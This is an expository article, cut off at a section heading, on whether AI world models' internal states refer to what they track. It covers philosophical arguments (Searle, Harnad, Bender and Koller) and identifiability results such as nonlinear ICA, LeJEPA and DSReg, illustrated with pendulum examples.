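# Reference and Identifiability in AI World Models: Whether a Model's Internal States Refer to the Things They Track

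## What it takes to track, represent and refer

Reference is the relation between a word, or a state inside a system, and the thing, kind or property it picks out. The name "Saturn", for example, refers to a planet. AI systems that learn to predict text or video develop internal states that vary with things in the world, and philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether those states refer to the things or merely correlate with them. A prior, more mathematical question is how far the training data determine which internal states a system ends up with. Statisticians call this the question of identifiability.

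Both questions concern world models, the internal states and rules of change that a system uses to predict how its surroundings, or the source of its data, will behave. Researchers use the term inconsistently. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, notes that computer-vision researchers often use it to mean a video or 3D generator, and that papers can report strong progress under one meaning but not be comparable under another.

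### A pendulum, a camera and a log

Suppose a weight swings on a rigid rod in a laboratory, and two AI systems train on records of its motion. The camera model receives video of the pendulum and learns to predict the next frame. The log model, a language model, receives only an observer's long written log, with entries such as "10:14:03, eleven degrees left, moving right", and learns to predict the next word.

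Without friction, the angle θ between the rod and the vertical obeys θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ, where g is the strength of gravity and L is the length of the rod. The angle and speed at one moment are therefore enough to compute the rest of the swing. But a video frame is a grid of brightness values and does not record angle or speed directly. The angle is a latent variable, a quantity that helps produce the data but is not part of them.

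In a camera-fed system, engineers build components meant to contain the world model. *World Models* (2026), another survey, describes two of them. An encoder compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, and a dynamics model, which the survey treats as the core of the system, computes the next list from the current one. If the system can act, the dynamics model also takes its action as input, but here the pendulum swings freely, so there is no action to include. One frame does not show which way the weight is moving, so the encoder must also use earlier frames, as the encoders in the Dreamer family of models do.

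The log model has no parts with those names. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how such a network is trained. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, and an algorithm then adjusts its weights to improve the prediction. If the log model's activations include something like the pendulum's angle and speed, it arose because it helped predict the words, and researchers have to search for it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) discusses a case where this happened, in a network that learned only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Its developers found a single neuron whose activation was a state-of-the-art predictor of whether the reviewer was pleased.

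Li and colleagues offer a definition that covers both kinds of system. There is a world W, and an observation function α that turns states of the world into data. The network computes an internal state from the data by a function f₁ on the way to its output. That internal state contains a world model if some simple function g recovers from it what a simple or humanly describable summary φ would give if applied to the world directly:

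φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for each state w of the world.

In the camera model, α is the camera and φ picks out the angle. The equation then requires that a number computed from the activations by a simple formula match the angle someone would measure on the pendulum with a protractor. In the log model, α is a longer process that includes the observer's eyes and handwriting. The definition deliberately omits rules of change and covers only the present state. It also makes accurate prediction insufficient, since a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe and few people would call the table a model of the game. A network that engineers call a "world model" may not contain one in this sense.

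A feature of a model is identifiable if all models that fit the same data equally well agree on it. The length of the pendulum's rod is not identifiable from a log of angles and times, because gravity and length enter the equation only as the ratio g/L. A rod twice as long under gravity twice as strong would pass through the same angles at the same times. However many entries the log has, they determine only the ratio, unless the observer also records the length. Internal states can also fail to be identifiable. One trained copy of the camera model may code "left" as positive, while another, started from different random weights, may code it as negative. If each copy's rule of change fits its own coding, their predicted frames match pixel for pixel. The two copies' codes for the pendulum's position then differ only in sign.

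### From tracking to reference

An internal state tracks a thing when the state varies reliably with it. For example, if the activation of one unit in the camera model rises as the pendulum swings left and falls as it swings right, the unit tracks the pendulum's angle. The pendulum's shadow on the wall also tracks the angle, but the shadow is hardly about the pendulum in the way a sentence can be.

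Machine-learning researchers often call any activation pattern that correlates with a feature of the input a "representation". Philosophers usually require more, and Millière and Buckner set out two conditions on which theories of content have largely converged. The state must reliably carry information about the feature, and that information must guide what the system does. The shadow fails the second condition because nothing in the room uses it. An experimenter can test whether the unit meets this condition by setting its activation to the value it normally has at twenty degrees left and checking whether the next predicted frame shows the weight swinging from that position.

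A unit could pass and still lack the capacity to be wrong. The standard illustration, which Millière and Buckner repeat, is a frog with a neural state caused by flies and occasionally by bees. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about flies-or-bees and the frog never makes a mistake. The same problem arises if a moth settles on the camera lens and the unit jumps to its value for twenty degrees left while the pendulum hangs straight down. This is an error if the unit represents the pendulum's angle, but not if it represents only a dark patch in one part of the frame. Both descriptions fit the same record of when the unit is active, so correlations alone cannot decide between them. Theories of content therefore usually appeal to function, meaning what the state is supposed to respond to, given the history that shaped it or, for some artificial systems, the designers' intentions.

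Reference requires something still more specific. If a technician moves the camera to an identical pendulum overnight, and the unit follows the new one perfectly in the morning, the unit could be right about the new pendulum, wrong about the old one, or only ever have been about whichever pendulum is in front of the camera. A claim about what the unit refers to has to say which of these is true.

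The distinction between referring and being correct is easier to see with words. In *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad (2024) says that content words have referents but only whole propositions have meaning. "Cat" has a referent, "the cat is on the mat" has a truth value, and "if" has only rules of use. An observer who writes "the pendulum is at rest" while it is swinging has referred to the pendulum and said something false about it.

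Philosophers call aboutness intentionality. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, defines it as the feature of certain mental states that directs them at objects and states of affairs, so beliefs and desires have it but undirected anxiety does not. Under this definition, only mental states can have intentionality. Others use the word for any state that is about something, and ask separately whether the aboutness is original to the system or derived from the people who interpret it.

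It also matters whether the claim is about a model's words or its internal states. When the log model prints "the pendulum is far left", the word "pendulum" may refer to the pendulum simply because it is an English word in an English sentence. Words in a book refer in the same way, without the book having any relevant internal states. The printout therefore doesn't show that the activations that produced it refer to anything. The camera model prints no words, so any reference must belong to its internal states. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, observes that "having semantics" can mean outputting words with content, having internal states with content, or understanding words. Søgaard also separates inferential semantics, which relates pieces of text to each other, from referential semantics, which relates text to the world. The log model might master inferential semantics,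 so that "moving left" leads it to expect a larger angle to the left or a turn, but this would not show that it has referential semantics.

A state can track the pendulum, represent its angle and refer to it without the system understanding or experiencing anything. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), which extends an older worry about symbols to networks that compute with vectors, argues that some language models have internal states that refer. In a later note, Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that such content does not entail a mind, an understanding of language or consciousness. Harnad, who denies that ChatGPT understands, also separates contact with the world from feeling. In his view, ChatGPT lacks both feeling and sensory and motor contact with the things its words stand for, and even if a robot had that contact, nobody could explain how or why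 it felt anything.

### The Chinese room, the dictionary and the octopus

The log model is a small version of a system that philosophers debated long before anyone built a good one. The main arguments against such a system are thought experiments, and they have not settled the debate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided over whether models understand what they read and write.

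Searle argues against "strong AI", the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally understands because of its program. His example is a story program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale. Given a story in which a man storms out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, though the story never said so. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the characters to one another by shape. By following the rules, he produces answers that pass for a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. He argues that a computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Searle still holds that machines can think, because he takes brains to be machines that think thanks to their physical causal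 powers, which a program alone does not supply.

One common reply is that the man is only a component and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand the characters. This answer assumes that if the man does not understand, no process he carries out does either, which is what the reply disputes. Searle's argument also bears less directly on reference than on understanding. He contrasts the part of the man that knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers with the part that knows only which squiggle follows which. But knowing that a word refers to something requires more than the word referring to it, so the man's ignorance does not by itself show that the characters in the room refer to nothing. Searle does hold that they refer to nothing, except in the minds of the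 people who write the program and those who read its output.

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) deals more directly with reference. Harnad asks how the interpretation of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system instead of "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". His example is learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more characters. Learning Chinese this way as a second language would be very hard, though people who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar by drawing on a language they already know and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language, and he adds in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary.

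Harnad's argument has a narrower target than Searle's. It applies to pure symbol systems, which combine arbitrary tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shape. In 1990 he did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he made them part of his proposal for connecting symbols to the world. A network learns which features of sensory input reliably identify horses, and the name "horse" is attached to that category. "Stripes" is grounded in the same way. "Zebra", defined as a horse with stripes, then inherits its connection to the world from those words, so someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one. The log model is hard to place in this scheme. Because it is a network, the 1990 argument as stated does not cover it, but it can learn only from the kind of material a dictionary contains. By 2024 Harnad was certain that large language models lack direct grounding.

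*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) moved the argument from the program to the training data. It defines meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. In its thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands chat by telegraph. An octopus taps the undersea cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the wire and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well. When the remaining islander sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks how building it went, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", because the islander supplies the meaning. But it fails when she asks how to use a couple of sticks to defend herself against a bear. The octopus has never encountered a stick or a coconut and could not pick one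 out from a set of objects.

Searle assumes that his room performs perfectly but denies that it understands. Bender and Koller predict that the performance itself will break down, and this prediction has held up poorly. When they gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model, their example of a person asking for help with a bear, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, as Millière and Buckner report. Bender and Koller also argued that an octopus without meaning would need to memorise infinitely many exchanges, but language models demonstrably produce text that is absent from their training data. None of this refutes their claim that meaning cannot, in principle, be learned from form alone. Chatbots are trained further on human judgements after they learn to predict text, so they learn from more than form. And someone who defines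 meaning by its link to intents can accept any level of fluency and still ask where the link came from.

Searle argues that adding a camera would not produce understanding. If a robot's television camera supplied some of the characters arriving in his room, he might not know it, and he would go on matching shapes. He also rejects simulating a brain neuron by neuron. If a man operated a system of water pipes with one connection for each synapse, there would be no understanding in the man or the pipes. Searle's argument, if it works, therefore counts against both pendulum models. Harnad thinks sensory input is the right place to start, but a camera image does not by itself mean its object, and the camera model would still need names and a way of combining them into propositions. Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn meaning from text together with other data, provided the data connect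 the two. They expect a system trained on English text and photographs, with nothing linking them, to fail at questions about what a picture shows. On their view, having both the log model and the camera model would be no improvement until something paired the log entries with the camera frames.

### Two gaps

There are two gaps between a swinging pendulum and the claim that a state inside a machine refers to it. The first is between the data and the internal model. Many internal models may fit the camera frames or log entries equally well, and training may produce any of them, or a patchwork of shortcuts in which no state follows the pendulum's angle. The second is between the internal model and its referent. Even if the data forced every successful system to contain a state that followed the angle exactly, that state could still be about the pendulum, the image on the camera's sensor, the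 words in the log, or nothing.

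## What a stream of observations determines about a learned world model

How far training data determine a model's internal states depends on the kind of world that produced the data. Mathematicians have worked out the answer exactly for a few simple kinds. The freely swinging pendulum is not one of them, because a single frame doesn't show its speed, and because its speed depends on its angle and is greatest as it passes the vertical. A world with two heavily damped pendulums is easier to reason about. Suppose they hang side by side in front of the camera, and random draughts nudge each one left or right. Because neither swings freely, a single frame shows the whole state of this world, which consists of the two angles.

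Let z = (z₁, z₂) stand for the two angles, each measured in standard deviations from the vertical. The camera turns them into an image x = g(z), where g covers everything from the lens to the pixel grid. (Li and colleagues called this function α.) An encoder f turns the image into a pair of numbers. The composed map h = f∘g therefore takes the angles to the internal state, with h(z) = f(g(z)). A perfect encoder would give h(z) = z. Nobody can check this from the video alone, because the video doesn't contain z. At most, we can work out which maps h are compatible with successful training.

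### Identifiability, exact and up to an equivalence

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, treat a model as a family of probability distributions P_θ, one for each setting θ of its parameters. The family is identifiable if different settings always produce different data:

if P_θ₁(x) = P_θ₂(x) for every possible observation x, then θ₁ = θ₂.

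The equation of the freely swinging pendulum is not identifiable, because doubling both gravity and the length of the rod changes no entry in the observation log. A better estimation method would not help, because identifiability is a property of the model family.

Exact identifiability is usually too strong a requirement for a world model. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) gives the example of a robot at a table with a red block and a blue block. One trained model may store the red block in slot one and the blue in slot two, and another may do the reverse. If each model also assigns the effects of its actions to the matching slots, the two make the same predictions and decisions. The paper therefore uses a weaker definition. It starts from a choice of which differences don't matter, and W₁ ~ W₂ means that two world models differ only in those ways. A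 class of world models is identifiable up to ~ if any two members that fit the data equally well satisfy W₁ ~ W₂.

The two pendulums show how large the leftover difference can be. Define two new quantities,

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,

which amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. If z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, then so are u and v. Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. Now build a rival model of the laboratory in which u and v are the basic quantities, and in which the camera function first converts them back to angles and then renders the image. Every image has the same probability under both models.

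When both weights hang one standard deviation to the left, with left as positive, u is about 1.41 and v is 0. A network that had learned u and v would have one unit for the weights' shared displacement and another for the difference between them. It would hold all the information in the video, but a researcher looking for a unit that tracked only the left pendulum would not find one. Statisticians have known this problem for decades in factor analysis, where it is called factor rotation.

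### Why independence is not enough

The rotation is undetectable only because the latents are Gaussian. If each angle were instead spread evenly between two limits, the possible pairs would fill a square, and rotating by 45 degrees would turn the square into a diamond. In a diamond, an extreme value of u forces v to be near zero, so u and v would no longer be independent and the rotation could be detected. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this dependence. If the data are a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian latents, it recovers them up to their order, scale and sign.

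A camera does not mix latents linearly, and in 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that independence is far too weak to identify the latents when g can be any smooth invertible function. Their argument uses a construction by the statistician Darmois, which we can apply to the brightness of two pixels. For each frame, we take all the frames in which pixel 1 has the same brightness and define r as the fraction of them in which pixel 2 is darker than in the current frame. Whatever the brightness of pixel 1, r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so r is independent of pixel 1. We can also reconstruct both pixels from pixel 1 and r. Pixel 1 therefore passes the independence test for being a latent variable. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this absurd, since the same argument would qualify any observed variable as a component. Specifying the latents' distributions in advance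 doesn't help, because we can stretch pixel 1 and r to match any distributions. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that the construction yields independent outputs even when the true sources are not independent.

So a network that compresses images into independent numbers is not guaranteed to find the angles. Many popular generative networks also assume Gaussian latents, which, as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, adds the rotation problem.

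### What extra structure buys

The 1999 result ignores the order of the frames. Using that order rules out many more candidate latents. If the two angles are independent, the left angle now is also independent of the right angle one second ago, two seconds ago and so on, so a candidate pair of latents must be independent at all these time lags. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved in 2017 that this requirement is enough to recover every latent up to a monotonic change of scale, provided each latent depends strongly enough on its own past and is sufficiently non-Gaussian. The encoder might stretch large angles more than small ones, but it would not mix the two pendulums.

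Changing conditions can do similar work. Suppose the draughts vary in strength over the day and a researcher knows which period each frame comes from. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch the proof for this case. In period τ, let the log density of latent i have the form bᵢ(zᵢ) + λ_τ,ᵢ qᵢ(zᵢ), where only the number λ changes between periods. The log density of an image is the sum of these terms plus a correction for how the camera stretches space. Write the same expression for a rival model that fits equally well, with tildes on its quantities, and set the two equal. Then subtract the equation for period 0 from the equation for each later period. Everything that stays constant over the day cancels, including the awkward correction for the camera, and what remains is

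Σᵢ α_τ,ᵢ qᵢ(zᵢ) = Σᵢ α̃_τ,ᵢ q̃ᵢ(z̃ᵢ), where α_τ,ᵢ = λ_τ,ᵢ − λ₀,ᵢ.

With enough periods, these linear equations force the rival's features q̃ to be linear combinations of the true features q, and ordinary ICA can undo a linear mixture. Two pendulums need at least three periods, and the strength of the draughts must not always change by the same factor for both. If only the strength of the draughts changes, then q(z) = z², and the data determine how far each weight hangs from the vertical but not on which side. The proof also works if the known period is replaced by any other recorded label that shifts the latents' distributions, such as the identity of the subject in a medical study.

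Other results instead restrict how the latents affect the observations. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) uses such restrictions, without time order or labels, to recover each latent up to order and an invertible change of scale.

Actions taken in the world provide further structure. *World Action Verifier* (2026) relies on a theorem by Lachapelle and colleagues for worlds in which each latent's next value depends on only a few of the current latents and actions. Under that condition too, the data determine the latents up to order and a separate change of scale for each. Videos often lack a record of what the person in them was trying to do. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) shows that knowing who was acting can partly make up for this. Demonstrators have different habits, and if a demonstrator's identity affects the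 next frame only through the chosen action, these differences can reveal both the hidden actions and their effects.

### The LeJEPA theorem

Most of these guarantees allow each latent's scale to be distorted nonlinearly. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) proves a result that rules out this distortion for a method already in use.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) encodes two related observations, here a frame and a slightly later one, and is trained to make their codes similar rather than to reconstruct pixels. An encoder could do this trivially by giving every frame the same code. LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, prevents this by also pushing the distribution of codes across all frames towards a standard Gaussian.

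The theorem concerns worlds that meet three conditions. Each latent varies and changes independently of the others, the overall distribution of latents is the same at both moments, and the next value of a latent is some function of its current value plus independent noise. The main result then adds that the latents are Gaussian and that they change by the rule

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive values. The two damped pendulums fit this well for small angles. Damping and gravity pull each weight back towards the vertical, which gives ρz, and the draughts supply η.

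In terms of the composed map, training minimises the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² while keeping h(z) distributed as a standard Gaussian. If there are N latents and N numbers in the code, expanding the square gives

loss = 2N − 2 Σᵢ E[hᵢ(z′) hᵢ(z)],

because each number in the code has variance 1. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as maximising how well each number in the code correlates with its own later value.

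The proof works out which functions of a Gaussian variable keep the highest correlation. Any such function splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, built from the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and their successors. The transition shrinks each part by a different amount. For the quadratic part, the expected value of z′² − 1, given z, is

ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1),

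so its correlation across the two frames is ρ² where the linear part has ρ. A part of degree d has correlation ρᵈ, and parts of different degree don't correlate with each other at all. If w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the shares of a feature's variance at each degree, its total correlation is

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ,

with equality only when w₁ = 1.

Take ρ = 0.9. The feature z/√2 + (z² − 1)/2 has half its variance in the linear part and half in the quadratic part. It scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.855, while plain z scores 0.9. Its contribution to the training loss is 0.29 instead of 0.20. (The bent feature isn't Gaussian either, but the proof doesn't need that. It is enough that the numbers in the code have mean zero and variance one, and don't correlate with each other.)

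At the optimum, every number in the code must therefore be a weighted sum of the true latents, and the constraint on the code makes the weights into a rotation, possibly with a reflection:

h(z) = Qz, with QQᵀ = I.

The codes then also follow the true rule of change, z′ = ρz + noise, in the rotated axes. Klindt and colleagues verified their proofs in the Lean proof checker, taking some standard background results as axioms. The theorem gives structural identifiability, which means that the codes match the true latents, a stronger result than agreement between repeated training runs.

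The objective needs both the Gaussian constraint and the term that pulls successive codes together. In one experiment, Klindt and colleagues scrambled two Gaussian latents by rotating each point about the origin through an angle proportional to its distance from the centre. This spiral transformation is highly nonlinear, but the scrambled data are still exactly Gaussian. An encoder that returned its input unchanged would therefore satisfy the Gaussian constraint without undoing the scrambling. Only the term that pulls successive codes together undoes it. In larger simulations with up to 2,048 latents, a linear function of the codes explained more than 99.9% of the latents' variance. The encoders in those simulations had an architecture that mirrored the scrambling function, so the results test the objective, not whether an ordinary network could invert the scrambling.

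Training never reaches the exact optimum, so a further theorem covers codes that are close to it. If the loss exceeds the best value for a linear code by δ, and the codes meet the constraint, the mean squared distance between h(z) and some rotation of z is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.9 and an excess of 0.01, the bound is about 0.06. As ρ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the bound becomes useless, because a nonlinear code does almost as well as a linear one when frames are nearly identical.

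The rotation remains undetermined, but this need not matter for planning. If the cost of a plan depends on, say, the distance between the final state and the goal, then rotating every state doesn't change the costs, and Klindt and colleagues prove that the best plan is the same in either set of axes. The rotation does matter for what a unit refers to, because a planner that reaches every goal may still have no unit for the left pendulum.

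### Only Gaussian latents will do

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Among worlds that meet the three conditions, Gaussian latents are the only ones for which every optimal code is linear. The argument treats the changes as continuous in time with noise of constant strength K. If p is the density of a latent, its most predictable features φ then satisfy

(K/p)(pφ′)′ = −λφ

for some positive number λ. Suppose such a feature is a straight line, φ(z) = az + b. Then φ′ is the constant a, and the equation reduces to aK(log p)′ = −λ(az + b). The slope of log p is a straight line, so log p is a downward parabola, and a density whose logarithm is a downward parabola is Gaussian. For any other distribution the most predictable feature still rises or falls steadily with the latent, but along a curve.

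Gaussian latents are the one case where linear ICA fails and LeJEPA works, because the two methods remove different ambiguities. Linear ICA starts from a linear mixture and has to find the right rotation, which can't be determined if the latents are Gaussian. LeJEPA allows an arbitrary nonlinear mixture and uses the latents' Gaussian distribution to undo the nonlinearity, but leaves the rotation undetermined.

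The Hermite argument requires more than Gaussian latents. Suppose a pendulum's angle flipped sign between frames whenever the weight was within one standard deviation of the vertical. The angle's overall distribution would remain Gaussian, but the argument would no longer apply. Klindt and colleagues reply that no continuous drift with constant noise behaves this way over a short interval. That is a fair reply for a pendulum in a draught, but less obviously so for a world with collisions or switches.

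The latents must also change at similar speeds, the fastest less than twice as fast as the slowest. If the left weight's angle has a correlation of 0.95 and the right weight's angle has one of 0.85, the square of the left weight's angle has a correlation of about 0.90, which is still higher than the right weight's. An encoder that outputs two numbers can then use both to encode the left weight. When Klindt and colleagues gave the latents different speeds, their trained encoders made this mistake. The condition is a problem for applying the theorem to ordinary video, where a lamp may stay still for an hour while a hand moves every second.

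### The same arm, moved in two ways

The most informative experiment used Reacher, a simulated arm with a shoulder joint and a wrist joint. The latents were the two joint angles, and the observations were 64-by-64-pixel images. Klindt and colleagues trained the same kind of encoder on two sets of image pairs. In the first set, they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution and changed them by the rule in the theorem. In the second, the angles came from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm towards goals.

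On the Gaussian data, a linear formula applied to the codes explained 95% of the variance in the joint angles when ρ was 0.9 or higher, and 67% when ρ was 0.3. On the policy's data, the result depended on how far apart in time the paired frames were. With consecutive frames, whose correlation was almost exactly 1, the formula explained 71% of the shoulder's variance and none of the wrist's. The best spacing was eight frames, where it explained 80% of the shoulder's variance and 78% of the wrist's. Even at that spacing, the true angles explained only half of the variance in the codes, which means much of what the encoder computed was not a linear function of the angles.

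The policy's data violated several assumptions at once. The angles were not Gaussian, the joints moved at different speeds, and the shoulder often turned past the point where its angle wraps around, so the experiment can't show which violation worsened recovery. Klindt and colleagues also tested both encoders on images of Gaussian poses, which put the encoder trained on the policy's data at a further disadvantage. In a separate simulation that varied only the shape of the latents' distribution, recovery peaked at the Gaussian, but LeJEPA's performance fell off slowly on either side. Still, the arm, the rendering and the architecture were the same in both Reacher conditions, so whether the internal state lined up with the joint angles depended on how the arm moved during data collection.

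### Telling an action's effect from a habit

LeJEPA's theorem covers systems that only observe the world. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) extend it to worlds where actions also affect the state. In their setting, the state changes by z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + noise, where a_t is the action. The model learns an encoder and a predictor F, which predicts the next code from the current code and the action. They prove that, under two conditions, the best encoder and predictor recover the state and the matrices A and B, all in the same rotated axes.

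The current state and action predict some share of the variance in each latent's next value. If the smallest share exceeds the square of the largest, no nonlinear feature of an easily predicted latent is more predictable than a harder latent, which keeps the encoder from learning such a feature in place of the harder latent. Shares of 0.8 and 0.7 meet this condition because 0.8² = 0.64, but shares of 0.9 and 0.7 do not because 0.9² = 0.81. The condition is sufficient but evidently not necessary, since the errors in Zhang and colleagues' simulations changed smoothly across the boundary.

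The other condition is that the actions must vary even when the state doesn't. Suppose a technician always pushes one of the pendulums back towards the vertical with a force equal to half its displacement, a = −0.5z. If the true values are A = 0.9 and B = 0.4, the next angle is on average 0.9z − 0.2z = 0.7z. A model with A = 0.7 and B = 0, in which pushing has no effect, makes the same prediction. The two models' predictions will match until someone pushes differently.

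A little randomness in the pushes makes the right answer identifiable in principle, but not necessarily easy to learn. If the random part of the action has standard deviation σ, Zhang and colleagues show that a predictor with a small error on habitual actions can have an error 1/σ² times larger on freely varied ones, or 100 times larger at σ = 0.1. Their construction shows how large the gap can be, and a given trained model may do better. In simulations with four observation functions, models trained without random variation predicted the results of habitual actions accurately and those of alternative actions badly, and planners that used these models missed their targets. The theory covers only linear dynamics with Gaussian noise and observations that reveal the full state.

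Prediction from actions can also mislead when something hidden influences both the action and the outcome. Suppose the technician pushes whenever they feel a draught, which the camera doesn't record. A model trained on the video will attribute some of the draught's effect to the push. According to Kori and Russo, a prediction given an action can count as the effect of that action if either someone randomised the actions or no unrecorded cause affects both action and outcome once the state is known. Every state and action of interest must also have some chance of occurring together. Passive data generally determine only part of the causal graph among the latents. They determine which variables are directly linked and the direction of some arrows, but several graphs with different arrows can fit the data equally well.

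### Removing the rotation

LeJEPA's guarantee leaves one ambiguity, a rotation of the latents. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that no criterion based on the distribution of the codes can detect this rotation, because their Gaussian distribution is the same in every direction. The paper instead uses which parts of the image each latent affects.

In the laboratory, the left weight affects the pixels it passes through and the right weight affects a different set. Suppose each set has 100 pixels. If the latents are the weights' angles, a table with one row per pixel and one column per latent has 200 active entries, meaning entries where the latent affects the pixel. If the latents are u and v instead, changing either one moves both weights and so affects all 200 pixels, which gives 400 active entries. DSReg searches through the rotations for the one with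 the fewest active entries.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the sparsest rotation recovers each latent individually, up to order and sign, under two assumptions. First, each latent must affect a different set of pixels, called its footprint. Second, the effects of different latents on a pixel must not cancel in some fixed proportion. (If two latents affect the same pixel, it must therefore respond nonlinearly, since two constant effects can always cancel.) Footprints may overlap, and one may even contain another. This improves on the sparsity conditions in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, which fail if a lamp lights the whole scene, because the lamp then affects every pixel that a weight affects.

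The method cannot separate two latents that have the same footprint. When Zheng and colleagues built such a case, it recovered the two latents jointly but not individually. Where the footprints differed, encoders trained from pixels did about as well after the DSReg rotation as after a rotation fitted using the true latents. The practical version of the method replaces the count of active entries with a sum of their sizes, which is easier to minimise but could in principle lead to a different rotation. All the tests used simulated or rendered data.

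The data leave only sign and order undetermined, meaning whether left is positive and which unit comes first. Neither seems a serious loss, because one unit will still track the left pendulum and another the right.

### Assumptions the data cannot confirm

Each of these theorems assumes that the true latents, which nobody has observed, have certain properties. A physicist might insist that the real variable is the sideways displacement of the weight, L sin θ, rather than the angle θ. Redescribing the laboratory this way changes g to compensate, so every video stays the same. If the angle is Gaussian, the displacement is not, and LeJEPA would recover the angle under either description. The physicist would consider that a distortion of the real variable.

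Klindt and colleagues accept that whether real latents are Gaussian is "unknowable from observations alone". They argue for the assumption on the grounds that a Gaussian builds in the least structure for a given mean and variance, and that sums of many small influences tend to be Gaussian. Data can count against the full set of assumptions, since the theorem implies that the learned codes should change by a linear rule with Gaussian noise. If no encoder produces such codes, the theorem does not apply to the world. Finding an encoder that does would show that some description of the world has the required form, but a further argument would be needed to show that this description picks out the world's real variables.

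Some assumptions are easier to check than others. The theorems assume that the code has as many dimensions as there are latents, and in two simulated settings Klindt and colleagues could infer the right number from the spread of the codes. Once the state is recovered, an engineer with a record of the actions can measure how much they vary in each state. But a latent that never affects the images can't be detected from them. Nor can anyone verify from the video that the true latents have distinct footprints, because DSReg returns the sparsest rotation whether or not the true latents are the sparse ones. Hidden common causes of actions and outcomes can't be detected in a passive record either, but an experimenter can avoid them by choosing the pushes at random.

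## What next-word prediction determines about a language model's representations

The guarantees for camera data all require assumptions about the latent variables. Language models such as the log model have a guarantee without such assumptions, which depends only on the last step of the computation. That step takes the same form in nearly all language models.

Suppose the log so far is x. The network turns x into a list of M numbers, the embedding f(x). It also stores a list of M numbers for every token y in its vocabulary, the unembedding g(y). To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the dot product f(x)·g(y). The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

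p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

Whatever the network has worked out about the pendulum can affect the next word only through f(x).

### A change that no prediction reveals

Suppose M = 2 and the vocabulary has three tokens, with g(left) = (1, 0), g(right) = (0, 1) and g(rest) = (0, 0). If the log so far produces f(x) = (2, 1), then left, right and rest have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

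Now add the second coordinate of every embedding to the first. This is a linear map A, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and it turns (2, 1) into (3, 1). To compensate, apply the inverse transpose of A, which has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), to every token's vector. Then g(left) becomes (1, −1) and the other two stay as they were. The score of "left" is 3 − 1 = 2, as before, and the other scores are still 1 and 0. The same trick works for any invertible A and any text, because

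(Af)·(A⁻ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg = f·g.

The two networks make identical predictions, but their internal geometry differs. Suppose another stretch of log has the embedding (1, −2), at a right angle to (2, 1). The change turns these embeddings into (−1, −2) and (3, 1) respectively, which are 135 degrees apart. LeJEPA's leftover rotation preserved angles and distances, but this change does not, so the model's predictions don't determine the angle a researcher would measure between two embeddings.

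Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared ten language models by ranking pairs of texts from nearest to farthest for each model. Rankings based on the similarity of next-token probabilities had an average correlation of 0.88 between models, while rankings based on the similarity of activations in a middle layer had an average correlation of only 0.62. The lower correlation does not by itself show that the models hold different information, since a change like the one above would also lower it.

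### The linear identifiability theorem

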